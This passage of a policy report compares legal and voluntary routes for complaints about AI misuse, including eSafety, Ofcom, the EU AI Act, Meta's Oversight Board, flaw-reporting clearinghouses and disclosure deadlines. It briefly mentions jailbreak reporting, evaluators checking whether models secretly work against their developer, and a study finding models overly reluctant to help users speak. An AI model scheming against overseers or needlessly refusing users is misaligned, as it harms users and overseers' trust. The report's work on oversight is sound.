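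If Doe had lived in Australia, the man's messages might have met this threshold. But she would first have had to complain to the service he used to send them, such as his email provider, so OpenAI might not have heard about the complaint. eSafety might have got the fake psychological reports taken down, or ordered the man to remove them, but he could have kept using ChatGPT to write more. OpenAI advises Australians that they can take complaints about abuse straight to eSafety, but for adult cyber abuse, eSafety expects them to have reported the material to a service first.

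The November amendment does more for complaints about AI. It creates a duty of care, under which online services must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft gave AI its own category, which covered services, including chatbots and image generators, that let people generate material and share it through other online services. *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (Goel, 2026) explains that companies will have to assess their risks every year and tell the regulator before they make significant changes that could create new ones. Such a rule might have required xAI to warn eSafety before it let anyone on X edit a stranger's photograph.

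Australians will also be able to sue a company for breaching this duty, alone or as a group, which Canada's bill does not allow. A future government may appoint an ombudsman to handle outside complaints, in addition to eSafety and the courts. The duty is due to take effect in about a year, according to Mint's *Google, Meta risk fines up to 5% of global revenue*, and the maximum fine is 5% of worldwide turnover or about A$109 million, whichever is higher. Technology companies have warned that penalties this large could lead them to remove too much content. Their lobby group DIGI also says the law is too vague, and objects that it would let the regulator use fake accounts and obtain information about people's use of online services.

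### British super-complaints

Ofcom examines platforms' systems and does not decide individual complaints, as its investigation of X illustrates. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to run their own complaints procedures and to open them to certain people who do not use the service, including the subject of a harmful post. This access is broader than under section 56 of the Canadian bill. But a person who gets a bad answer from the platform cannot appeal to Ofcom.

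Eligible organisations can also use the act's super-complaint procedure, which opened at the end of 2025, to ask Ofcom to look at a feature of a service, or at a company's conduct, that causes significant harm or seriously restricts free expression. To be eligible, an organisation must represent users or the public, be independent of the companies and have relevant expertise. A complaint must normally concern more than one service, but Ofcom can accept one about a single service if the matter is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people.

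A campaign group might have made a super-complaint about Grok's images in January 2026, since millions of pictures ought to meet the test for a single service. This would have been a slow way to get help, because Ofcom has about four months to consider whether a complaint is eligible and publish a response, which need not include enforcement. Ofcom wrote to X within days without waiting for a super-complaint.

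The procedure is more promising for problems that individuals cannot see. One person whose report goes unanswered cannot tell whether the company overlooked it or ignores all reports. A charity that has helped 300 stalking victims could show a pattern and report it to Ofcom without exposing its clients. The charity would still have to show that the act covers the service, which could be difficult for private chatbot conversations.

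The act also lets the government require platforms to offer independent dispute resolution. If it did, Britain would be closer to a system in which someone outside the company reconsiders individual decisions.

### Who can complain under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly to developers, but it gives different groups of complainants different rights. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the type of regulator that checks products, if they have grounds to think someone has breached the act. They do not have to contact the company first. Complaints about a chatbot built by the same company as its underlying model go to the European Commission through its online tool.

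The authority must take Article 85 complaints into account when it decides what to inspect, but the article does not give complainants a right to a decision on their own case. In practice, a complaint therefore resembles a submission under Canada's section 65.

Article 89 lets companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model complain that the model's developer has broken its obligations. The company has to explain the facts and the provisions involved. For example, a firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model could complain if it discovered that the developer had hidden a serious weakness. The firm's customers could not use this article to complain.

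Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. This is the closest the act comes to letting outside experts trigger regulatory action. The alert is much better suited to a model that can help many people make a weapon than to a single dangerous customer. A victim could write to the panel, but the panel would need evidence of a far wider problem before it could act.

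Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or source code, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over a developer are stronger than Ofcom's, but they concern the model, and the act gives the Commission no obvious way to order a developer such as OpenAI to reconsider an individual's report of misuse.

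The Digital Services Act covers individual decisions instead. If someone reports a post and disagrees with the platform's decision, they can take the dispute to a certified body outside the company without first using the platform's internal appeal. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform does not have to follow its decision. Nisha could have used this procedure in Europe to challenge X's answer, although not in time to get the picture taken down. The procedure does not fit a private chat, because there is no post to dispute.

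### The United States

American law sets a deadline for removing intimate images, but no federal body decides individual complaints about them. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to operate a removal procedure. The person in the picture, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law also covers realistic AI-made images.

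If a platform does not comply, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can treat the failure as an unfair or deceptive business practice and seek penalties. People can report their experience to the FTC, which may help it spot platforms that ignore requests. Unlike eSafety, the FTC does not rule on each disputed image or order the platform to remove it, so a victim whose request fails may still have to go to court.

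The act would have done little about many of Grok's pictures. Its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, and a bikini picture normally shows neither. The act also applies mainly to platforms where users share content, which includes X but generally not a chatbot that makes an image for one person.

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to the largest developers, but most misuse falls below its threshold, and the state can ignore reports from the public. The attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the law, but the law provides no remedy for a person who reports an incident.

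Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would each create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI. None is law, so victims cannot yet complain to any of these regulators.

### The complaint routes compared

The table shows Bill C-34 as introduced, and the Australian time limits after the November amendment.

| Route | Who may complain | Company first? | Deadline | Power to order a remedy | Applies to model developers? |
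|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: intimate images and child abuse material on social media | Anyone in Canada | Yes, with "best efforts" | 24 hours for the company, none for the Commission | Yes, including removal before a final decision | Only if they run a social network |
| Canada: chatbots | Anyone in Canada, through a general submission | No | None | Compliance orders, but no decision for the individual | Yes, if they run a large public chatbot |
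| Australia: cyberbullying and adult cyber abuse | The target or someone acting for them | Yes | 24 hours for the company, then 24 hours after a removal notice | Yes, against the service or the abuser | Not clearly, since complaints concern the service that carried the material |
| Australia: image-based abuse and illegal content | The person shown, or anyone for illegal content | No | 24 hours after a removal notice | Yes | Mainly if their service hosts or shares the material |
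| Britain: super-complaints | Eligible expert organisations | No | About four months for Ofcom's response | None from the complaint itself, though Ofcom can open an investigation | Only for services under the Online Safety Act |
| EU: AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | No | None | Against the AI system, with no decision for the individual | Yes |
| EU: AI Act, Article 89 | Companies building on the model | No | None | Yes, including restriction or withdrawal of the model | Yes |
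| EU: AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | No | None | Yes, the same as under Article 89 | Yes |
| EU: Digital Services Act disputes | People who posted or reported content | The platform must have made a decision, but no internal appeal is necessary | Normally 90 days | No, the decision does not bind the platform | Only if they run an online platform |
| US: Take It Down Act | The person shown or someone acting for them | Yes | 48 hours for the platform | The FTC can seek penalties but does not decide each request | Only if they run a platform for sharing content |
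| California: Senate Bill 53 | Anyone, about critical safety incidents | No | None for reports from the public | No remedy for the person reporting | Yes, the largest ones |

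## Oversight boards and clearinghouses that companies join voluntarily

Where the law gives someone like Jane Doe no right to a decision, a company can still choose to give her one by letting an outside body review how it handled her report and promising in advance to accept the result. No AI developer appears to have done this for misuse reports. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had a similar arrangement for posts for more than five years through its Oversight Board, and people who want AI companies to accept outside review usually start from that model. Others have proposed bodies that would pass reports to the right companies and press them for answers.

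### How Meta's Oversight Board works

The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as an independent body of 20 experts from around the world. Meta bars its employees and their spouses from membership and says it cannot fire a member.

Users can appeal Meta's decision about a particular post to the Oversight Board, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* explains. Someone who reported a post can appeal, as can someone whose post was removed, usually after first appealing to Meta. Meta can also refer cases it finds difficult or ask the Board for advice on a policy.

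Meta's Oversight Board hears very few of the appeals it receives. It has published more than 200 decisions in a little over five years, out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Even if "millions" meant only two million and the Board had decided 250 cases, it would have decided one request in 8,000. A decision can take months, though the Board can move faster.

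A decision on a single post binds Meta. The Board also makes recommendations about Meta's policies, which Meta has to answer but can refuse.

The Oversight Board issued both decisions and recommendations to Meta in two cases from September 2026. In the first, somebody had used AI to alter a television interview with a woman who promotes health education, in order to ridicule her. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reports that Meta automatically closed a report about the video and then an appeal, and removed the video only after the Board got involved. In the second, an AI-made video showed a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees. Meta had left it up partly because none of its "trusted partner" organisations had flagged it, but the Board decided that it broke Meta's rules on hateful conduct.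 The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes* reports that Meta promised to comply with both decisions within seven days. Meta has 60 days to answer the recommendations, which include prioritising reports about likely AI content.

The health campaigner's case resembles an unanswered misuse report. Probably no person at Meta had looked at the video until someone outside the company asked about it. But most people whose reports Meta closes in the same way will never get the Board's attention.

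Meta and the Board publish different figures on the Board's recommendations. Meta had responded to 326 of them by 31 December 2025, according to the company's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), but that count includes refusals. In the essay *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), two Board members write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the Board's 300-plus recommendations in whole or in part. However, Meta has not agreed to many of the Board's recent recommendations on labelling AI content, according to Engadget, and those are the ones closest to the subject of this report.

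Commentators disagree about what the Board is for. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* points out that the Board's charter refers to decisions about "important pieces of content", but that the Board also calls itself an "independent grievance mechanism". At about 40 decisions a year, it can clarify rules that affect many people, but it will not resolve most individual grievances. A similar board for an AI developer might well consider when OpenAI should call the police about a user, but it would almost certainly never have read Doe's email.

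The ability to refer cases to a board, as Meta can, may matter more for AI companies than for social media, since a referral from OpenAI is one way a board could have heard about the Tumbler Ridge account. But a company with no duty to refer cases can send only those it is comfortable discussing.

### Who pays, and who sets the remit

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has paid in. It committed $130 million at launch and $150 million in 2022, and in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. By spring 2026 the Board had received more than $280 million. That is over $1 million per published decision, although the money also covers the Board's policy work.

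The trust protects the Board from punishment for a decision it has already made. It gives much less protection against future funding cuts, because Meta chooses whether to add more money. Earlier in 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had significantly cut the Board's funding and had told members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases.

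On 28 May, the Oversight Board's co-chair wrote that Meta had committed enough extra money to keep the Board going through 2028, and would continue to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*). The Board did not disclose the amount, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Platformer put it at $13 million, a figure repeated in *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which adds that Meta may still stop paying after 2028. If the figure is right, the extra funding is less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year. It addresses the fear that the Board would soon run out of money, but the Board's survival beyond 2028 still depends on Meta.

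Meta also controls what the Board may review. In January 2025, without consulting the Board, it announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States and loosen its rules on hate speech. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 rights advocates and civil society groups then urged the members to resign together. Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026) reports that the Board carried on and sharply criticised the changes in April 2025.

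The most important limit here is that the Board needs Meta's approval to work for other companies. In autumn 2025 it began talks with Meta about advising AI companies, which would require changes to the Board's legal documents. Meta had not agreed by April 2026, according to Engadget. It had readily approved an earlier change so that the Board's trust could fund a new organisation to settle moderation disputes in Europe. Advising AI companies is more awkward because Meta competes with them, and Board members have spent years hearing confidential details of how Meta's systems work. Meta's worry is reasonable, but it makes a body set up and paid for by one company hard to share with its rivals, even if they are all willing.

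*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the Board's decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. The same is true of any voluntary body, and Meta seems to have kept to its agreement so far in decisions about single posts. But restoring a post is a very small burden for Meta, and a developer that risked being sued over a finding would have a much stronger reason to leave.

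### What the Board's members want from AI companies

Several members have argued in public that AI companies need something like the Board. One of them, the human rights advocate Nossel, responded to the "constitution" that Anthropic published in early 2026, an 80-page statement of the values it wants its model Claude to have. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel argues that the document tells Claude to mean well but gives people no way to object when Claude does harm. The constitution provides no appeals, remedies or outside review. Nossel wants clear rules, explanations when a decision seriously affects someone, and a way to contest harmful outputs and unexplained refusals. She would extend these protections to everyone the model might affect, not only its users.

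That last point would help Doe, who could have contested the fake psychological reports ChatGPT produced about her even if she had never used it. But contesting a report does not stop the man from requesting another. Someone has to review his account to do that, and Nossel's essay is about the model's behavior, not how a company should handle a dangerous customer.

Under Yoshino and Lemos's proposal, overseers must be able to make decisions that bind the company, control their own membership and rely on funding the company cannot withdraw. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms. The overseers need standards that the company cannot rewrite when convenient, such as international human rights law or rules it committed to in advance. They must publish their decisions with reasons, and the company must respond publicly to every decision, including advisory ones.

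The requirement for outside standards would have helped in Nisha's case. X's answer may have been correct under its own rules, but a reviewer who could also apply human rights law could at least have asked whether those rules were good enough. It is less clear what human rights law would have required OpenAI to do about the Tumbler Ridge account, where a user's privacy conflicted with other people's safety. The law requires a company to weigh the two but does not specify how much evidence of danger is enough to outweigh privacy.

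Anthropic's existing arrangements do not meet Yoshino and Lemos's standards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the company's directors and is supposed to hold the company to its mission. But the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders have some power to override it. It also oversees the company as a whole rather than reviewing complaints.

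The Board has started studying AI on its own. For a July 2026 report, it put political questions to ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The models were more likely to advise users against protesting governments that restrict speech, and often cited those countries' laws even though the researchers were asking from Australia. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) notes that the Board has no formal way to influence these companies.

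That research also shows that the Board's expertise is in law and free speech. It found models that were too reluctant to help people speak, whereas in most misuse cases the model was too helpful. Lawyers and free-speech experts would be good at spotting a user whom a company had banned unfairly. Judging whether a man's chats make him a danger to his ex-girlfriend takes different training, so a board for misuse reports would need some members who had it.

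The campaign has continued with another essay by a Board member, Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), in September, and the Oversight Board's open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), in October. In December 2025 Carozza called the Board's talks with other firms "really preliminary". A few months later, a source told Engadget that some AI companies had privately said they were open to working with the Board, but by July none had said so publicly. The Board's members also have an interest in finding new clients, particularly while their only funder is cutting back.

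Nossel concedes that the Board's powers are "sharply limited", but argues that people who call it toothless are really making the case for proper recourse. Their criticism does support that case, but it doesn't show that a voluntary board can provide such recourse.

In 2026 the Board began a pilot on Meta's decisions to disable whole accounts, one sign that its remit could grow in a useful direction. Disabling accounts is closer to what AI developers do about misuse. But the pilot responds to the frustration of users who have lost accounts, so a similar pilot at an AI company would not help Doe unless people could also appeal a decision not to ban someone.

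### A court inside each lab

Darmon and Reed (2026) argue in *Courts for AI Constitutions* that the reviewers should work inside the company. Each lab would set up its own court to interpret the document that governs its model's behaviour. A user who objected to an answer could flag it by pressing a button and writing a few sentences, and the model could also flag cases where it was unsure how to apply its rules. AI would sort the flags, perhaps only once a minimum number of users had raised the same issue. Five to seven full-time staff would then choose the cases, invite arguments from the public and publish their reasoning. The lab would use the rulings to train its next model, so a single ruling could affect a huge number of conversations.

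Some critics think Meta's Oversight Board failed because its decisions affected too few posts. Each decision applies only to identical posts in a similar context, so fewer than 250 cases made little difference among hundreds of billions of moderation decisions. The Board's decisions on individual posts are binding, but these critics wrongly say it could only make recommendations that Meta could refuse, which they attribute to its position outside the company. They also blame its part-time membership for its failure.

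The example of User Rights suggests that an outside body need not be slow. User Rights is one of the private bodies that settle disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act. It reviews several thousand cases a year and explains each decision in detail.

The internal court's members could see how the model works and get it changed, which is an advantage, but the court is poorly suited to misuse reports. It would hear complaints about the model's answers, and a filter that required several people to raise the same issue would throw out Doe's email, since she was the only person complaining about this man. The court would also be part of the company, so a judge who found that the company had ignored a warning would be producing evidence against their own employer. If the developer never passed misuse reports to the court, the court could not address the developer's failure to respond to them.

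Darmon and Reed are open to bringing in outside members later, or letting users elect them. A developer could also extend the court's job to cover the developer's own decisions about users. A published ruling on when violent chats justify calling the police would give an outside reviewer a definite standard to hold the company to.

### Bodies that pass reports on

Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) called for an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would send it standardised flaw reports, and it would forward each one to everyone who might need to act, including the developer, companies that host the model or build apps on it, and, where necessary, government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the centre would decide how long to keep them secret, handle requests for more time, and eventually tell the public. FLARE-AI, which Longpre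 later helped build, already does some of the forwarding but not the follow-up.

If a developer ignored the centre, the centre could still warn the other companies and publish the report after the deadline. That threat is fairly strong when the report concerns a flaw, because both attackers and customers will read the announcement. It is almost useless for a report like Doe's, because the centre could not publish it without exposing her, so OpenAI could continue to do nothing.

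An older proposal, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), included an independent panel to judge disputes. The paper observed that when a software company rejects a security report, the reporter's only recourse is to go public. Under the proposed procedure, the reporter would submit examples of a model contradicting its model card, the document in which a developer describes the model's intended use and limits. The developer could reject the report if it found that the examples were not real, fell outside the card's scope or were unrepresentative. The reporter could then appeal to the panel.

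The panel could ask for the developer's own data and look at confidential material without showing it to the reporter. This is the feature most worth copying for reviews of misuse reports. In Doe's case, a reviewer could read the man's chats and tell her only whether OpenAI had handled her report reasonably.

This procedure allows an appeal only after a rejection, so a developer can prevent one by not responding. Treating a long enough silence as a rejection would solve this in principle, but the developer would still have to take part. The panel would also be applying a model card that the developer wrote, so a vague or undemanding card would protect the developer.

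The most detailed recent plan is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for a jailbreak clearinghouse. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identity it had checked. Its staff would grade each jailbreak on a common severity scale, with help from outside specialists, and then tell all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. The developers would have a limited time to fix the problem. After that, the clearinghouse would help the reporter publish their findings, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how often each model had been broken and how long the fixes took.

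The idea for a clearinghouse comes from the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of vulnerabilities in ordinary software since 1988. No single company can suppress a report forever, because the center has it too. A clearinghouse would have given Barton-Cooper an independent grade for the jailbreak he reported to xAI and a date after which he could discuss it publicly. Its figures would also have included xAI's failure to respond.

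Publishing figures is the clearinghouse practice that would carry over best to misuse. A clearinghouse could publish how many misuse reports it had sent to each developer, how many had received an answer from a person and how long that took, without naming a victim or a user. Its staff could also mark a report as a threat to life before it entered a support queue. Unlike a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, it would have to hold many accusations, some of them false, against named people. A developer that did not mind poor figures could also keep ignoring the clearinghouse.

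### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House auditors

Big developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, threats of unauthorised access or manipulation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. So far Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the sharing, but xAI has not. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements.

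The Forum describes no way for an outsider to bring it a complaint, and a report about one stalker would not fit any of its three categories. It hopes to add other AI companies and is considering sharing information with governments, but neither change would include the public. It does distinguish between being able to receive reports and being able to act on them, which anyone designing a complaints body should remember.

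Outside auditors may soon see much more of what developers do. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord in which AI companies made voluntary commitments. On 3 December it said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

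OpenAI has already signed up four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presents this as part of meeting the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but finds the access weaker than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards while OpenAI trains its models and uses them internally. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against the company. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not findings that are merely unflattering.

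None of this seems to involve hearing complaints from the public. Auditors could still check on a developer that doesn't respond to reports, if their contract covered it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such audits as outside checks on a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. If a developer claimed that a person read every report of a death threat within a day, an auditor could test the claim against a few hundred reports. That might reveal that reports were being neglected, though the people who sent them would probably never hear from the auditor.

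AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls it a conflict of interest for developers to choose their own auditors. It prefers compulsory liability insurance, which would put the insurer's own money at risk. An insurer that might have to pay Doe's damages would have good reason to ask how many warnings had gone unread.

### What a regulator behind the body would add

In August 2026 a Lawfare podcast discussed reports that the White House might set up an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Like the Oversight Board, it is funded by those it oversees, but a firm that buys and sells securities for the public generally has to belong to FINRA and cannot leave because it dislikes a decision.

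Investors can complain to FINRA about a broker. Firms must keep customers' written complaints and send FINRA figures on them every quarter, so complaints are recorded even if the firm ignores them. FINRA can demand documents and testimony, and it can fine, suspend or expel a firm that refuses. An expelled firm generally can no longer do business with the public.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can penalise it for failing to enforce them. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, for not policing its members properly. Nobody has that kind of power over Meta's arrangement with its Oversight Board. If Meta stops referring cases or paying into the trust, the Board can do little more than complain in public.

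With a similar backstop, an AI developer that left a warning unanswered would have to hand over its record of the warning, and a regulator could step in if the industry body dropped the matter. FINRA's rules would still need to change to work for someone like Doe. A firm or broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, but an investor whose complaint FINRA closes has no equivalent appeal. A firm's customers can usually make it arbitrate their claims for money, but a stalker's target may not be a customer of the AI developer.

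## Choosing when the outside body steps in

A reviewer with FINRA's power to demand records would still need a rule for when to use it. The reviewer might wait until the company has missed a deadline or given a bad answer, or until complaints form a pattern. It might step in at once when someone is in danger, or open files on its own initiative. The test in Article 17 of the Rome Statute starts with whether a state has failed to act, and a test in Canada's Bill C-34 is whether people complaining about social media have first used their "best efforts" with the company. Most such rules require someone to prove that a condition has been met before the reviewer can act, and a company may be able to prevent a review by producing the right paperwork.

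### What each trigger requires

A missed deadline is the easiest trigger to prove, because once the complainant produces a dated copy of the report, the company has to show that it answered in time. It is harder to decide what counts as an answer. OpenAI replied to Jane Doe within a day, so a rule that required only a reply would have kept a reviewer out from 14 November 2025 onwards. If the rule had instead required a decision by someone who had looked at the account, within the ten business days that OpenAI sets itself in Britain, a reviewer could have stepped in at the end of November. A company might still send the complainant a question on the ninth day and claim that this paused the deadline, so the rule should normally not let questions pause it.

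It is much harder to prove that an answer was inadequate. Nisha could have done so with screenshots of the image and X's reply, but Doe could not, because the proof was in chats she had never seen. A reviewer would have had to read the file before it could establish its right to do so. A low initial threshold would avoid this problem. The complainant might only have to point to something the answer ignored, such as a threat that arrived after the company's decision. A company can satisfy the adequacy test on paper with a long letter citing the right policies, or with a fix that covers only the example in the complaint.

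The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security firm Trend Micro, buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to the companies responsible. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that the initiative had complained about companies releasing "placebo" patches that did not fix the problem. It normally gave a company 120 days before publishing a flaw, but cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws left by a failed patch. A reviewer of misuse reports could likewise give a developer less time when someone had to complain about the same user again.

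One victim does not have the numbers to prove a pattern of failures, but a charity, a clearinghouse or a regulator that collects statistics might. However, a company can make an average look good by closing thousands of simple reports in minutes while the difficult ones wait for weeks. X, for example, met its 24-hour average in Britain, but Ofcom still had concerns. Figures for the slowest tenth of reports, and separate figures for threats to life, would be harder to manipulate. Even with good figures, this trigger helps later victims more than it helps the people whose reports made up the pattern.

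If the trigger is grave or urgent harm, the outside body can step in even if the company has not failed. A victim or the police can often prove the danger with a voicemail or a message. When the danger appears only in someone's chats, the company alone can prove it, and can keep the outside body out by recording that the risk was serious but not imminent.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They studied arrangements in which independent evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's. One option is to start a review after a set event, such as a serious incident. These events may be hard to define precisely enough for developers to know when they must notify anyone. Many of them are visible only inside the company, and the two sides may disagree about whether an event warrants a review.

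A trigger based on a recorded action would leave less room for argument. For example, a developer might have to refer every account it bans over violence, whatever its staff think of the danger. A company could avoid referrals by issuing warnings instead of bans, but its records would then show that it had kept customers it was worried about.

A reviewer that acts on its own initiative does not need a complainant to prove anything, though the law could require it to give reasons or choose files at random. The reviewer must have access to the files, and a company can tidy its records before a scheduled visit. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider unannounced spot checks, which food and drug inspectors already use. They warn that these checks may be costly, because vetting and interviews are hard to arrange at short notice, and that developers may be less willing to accept them voluntarily.

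### The triggers applied to Grok and Tumbler Ridge

The table shows when each trigger would have fired if a review body had existed at the time. The missed-deadline trigger is based on an assumed two-day limit for the company to reply.

| Trigger | Grok | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | Not for Nisha, since X answered in about a day | Never, since nobody outside OpenAI had reported the account |
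| Inadequate answer | About 3 January 2026, if the reviewer could look beyond X's own rules | Never from a victim, but possibly in June 2025 if an employee had been free to complain |
| Pattern of failures | Late December or early January, depending on how many complaints the rule required | Probably never, on the strength of one account |
| Grave or urgent harm | On the first report of a sexualised image of a child, probably by early January | June 2025, if OpenAI had to refer cases that were serious but not imminent |
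| Own initiative | Any time from December, using Grok's public posts | Only if the reviewer happened to pick the account |

No individual complaint had to meet a test before Ofcom wrote to X on 5 January. A reviewer that stepped in when answers were inadequate could have acted about two days earlier, and one that watched Grok's public posts could have acted weeks earlier. Only a review that began in December could have led X to restrict Grok before someone altered Nisha's picture.

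A grave-harm trigger should have sent the shooter's account to the outside body in June 2025, if it had used the looser criteria OpenAI adopted after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI had been required to refer such cases. Random checks would have been a poor substitute, because a reviewer who read 50 of every 1,000 banned accounts would have had a one in 20 chance of picking that account.

The reviewer could improve those odds by reading every case in which staff disagreed about calling the police, as they did here. But employees who knew about the rule might stop putting their disagreements in writing. Charnock and colleagues see a similar risk with on-site evaluators, whose presence may lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

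### How software security deals with silence

A reply deadline would not have helped in either case. Deadlines are still worth considering, because security researchers have long used them against companies that ignore reports.

A researcher who hears nothing from a vendor, the company that makes the software, can publish the flaw alone or ask a coordinator for help. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center tries to verify the researcher's report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it tries to reach the vendor itself and plans for publication 45 days after its first attempt.

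Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. It tries to warn the vendor before publishing, and includes the vendor's statement even when the vendor disagrees with its assessment.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA coordinates reports about AI as well as ordinary software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows the agency to publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact a vendor, if the vendor does not respond "or will not establish a reasonable timeframe" for a fix. The second condition would be worth copying for misuse reports, because a company could not prevent publication just by replying.

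AI developers impose similar terms on other companies. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic commits to trying an outside coordinator if a vendor has not responded within 15 days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline, but allows publication when a vendor is unresponsive or "has not acted with appropriate diligence". These two conditions correspond to the missed-deadline and inadequate-answer triggers, and OpenAI decides whether they are met. Both policies apply to flaws that the developers find in other people's software and do not cover reports that the developers receive.

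Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, changed its rules in November 2026 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*).

| Who publishes | Usual period before publication | If the vendor is silent |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | The same |
| CISA | Depends on the case | As early as 45 days after the first contact attempt |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | The same |
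| Anthropic | 90 days; for flaws reported from 1 January 2027, 30 days if serious and 45 if not | An outside coordinator after 15 days under the new policy |
| OpenAI | No fixed period | May publish without the vendor's consent |

Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then wait another 30 for users to install the patch. It now publishes on the set day whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, though it will still track fixes. One reason is that AI has helped the team find several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. Agreeing with a vendor on whether a single flaw was fixed often took several messages, and Silvanovich writes that these negotiations were becoming unmanageable.

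A reviewer of misuse reports would face the same problem if it had to judge every answer before it could open a file. It could instead open the file on a set date and judge the answer afterwards. Unlike Project Zero, it would still have to make that judgement, because someone has to decide whether the user is dangerous.

There is some evidence that deadlines work. Project Zero (2019) reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another issued security updates twice as often. The team chose these two examples while defending its own deadline policy, so they do not show what happened across all vendors. It has at least applied the policy consistently, extending the deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases.

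A deadline is less effective when the vendor lacks the capacity to meet it. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that the company had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some projects may not have reached their deadline, and others may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But Anthropic has also given maintainers 30 more days for serious flaws already past its 90-day limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

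### What publication would do to a misuse report

Publishing a software flaw pushes the vendor to act because customers can then stop using the product, and the vendor can end the danger by releasing a patch. CERT/CC also thinks that researchers who have no responsible way to publish often feel forced to go public themselves.

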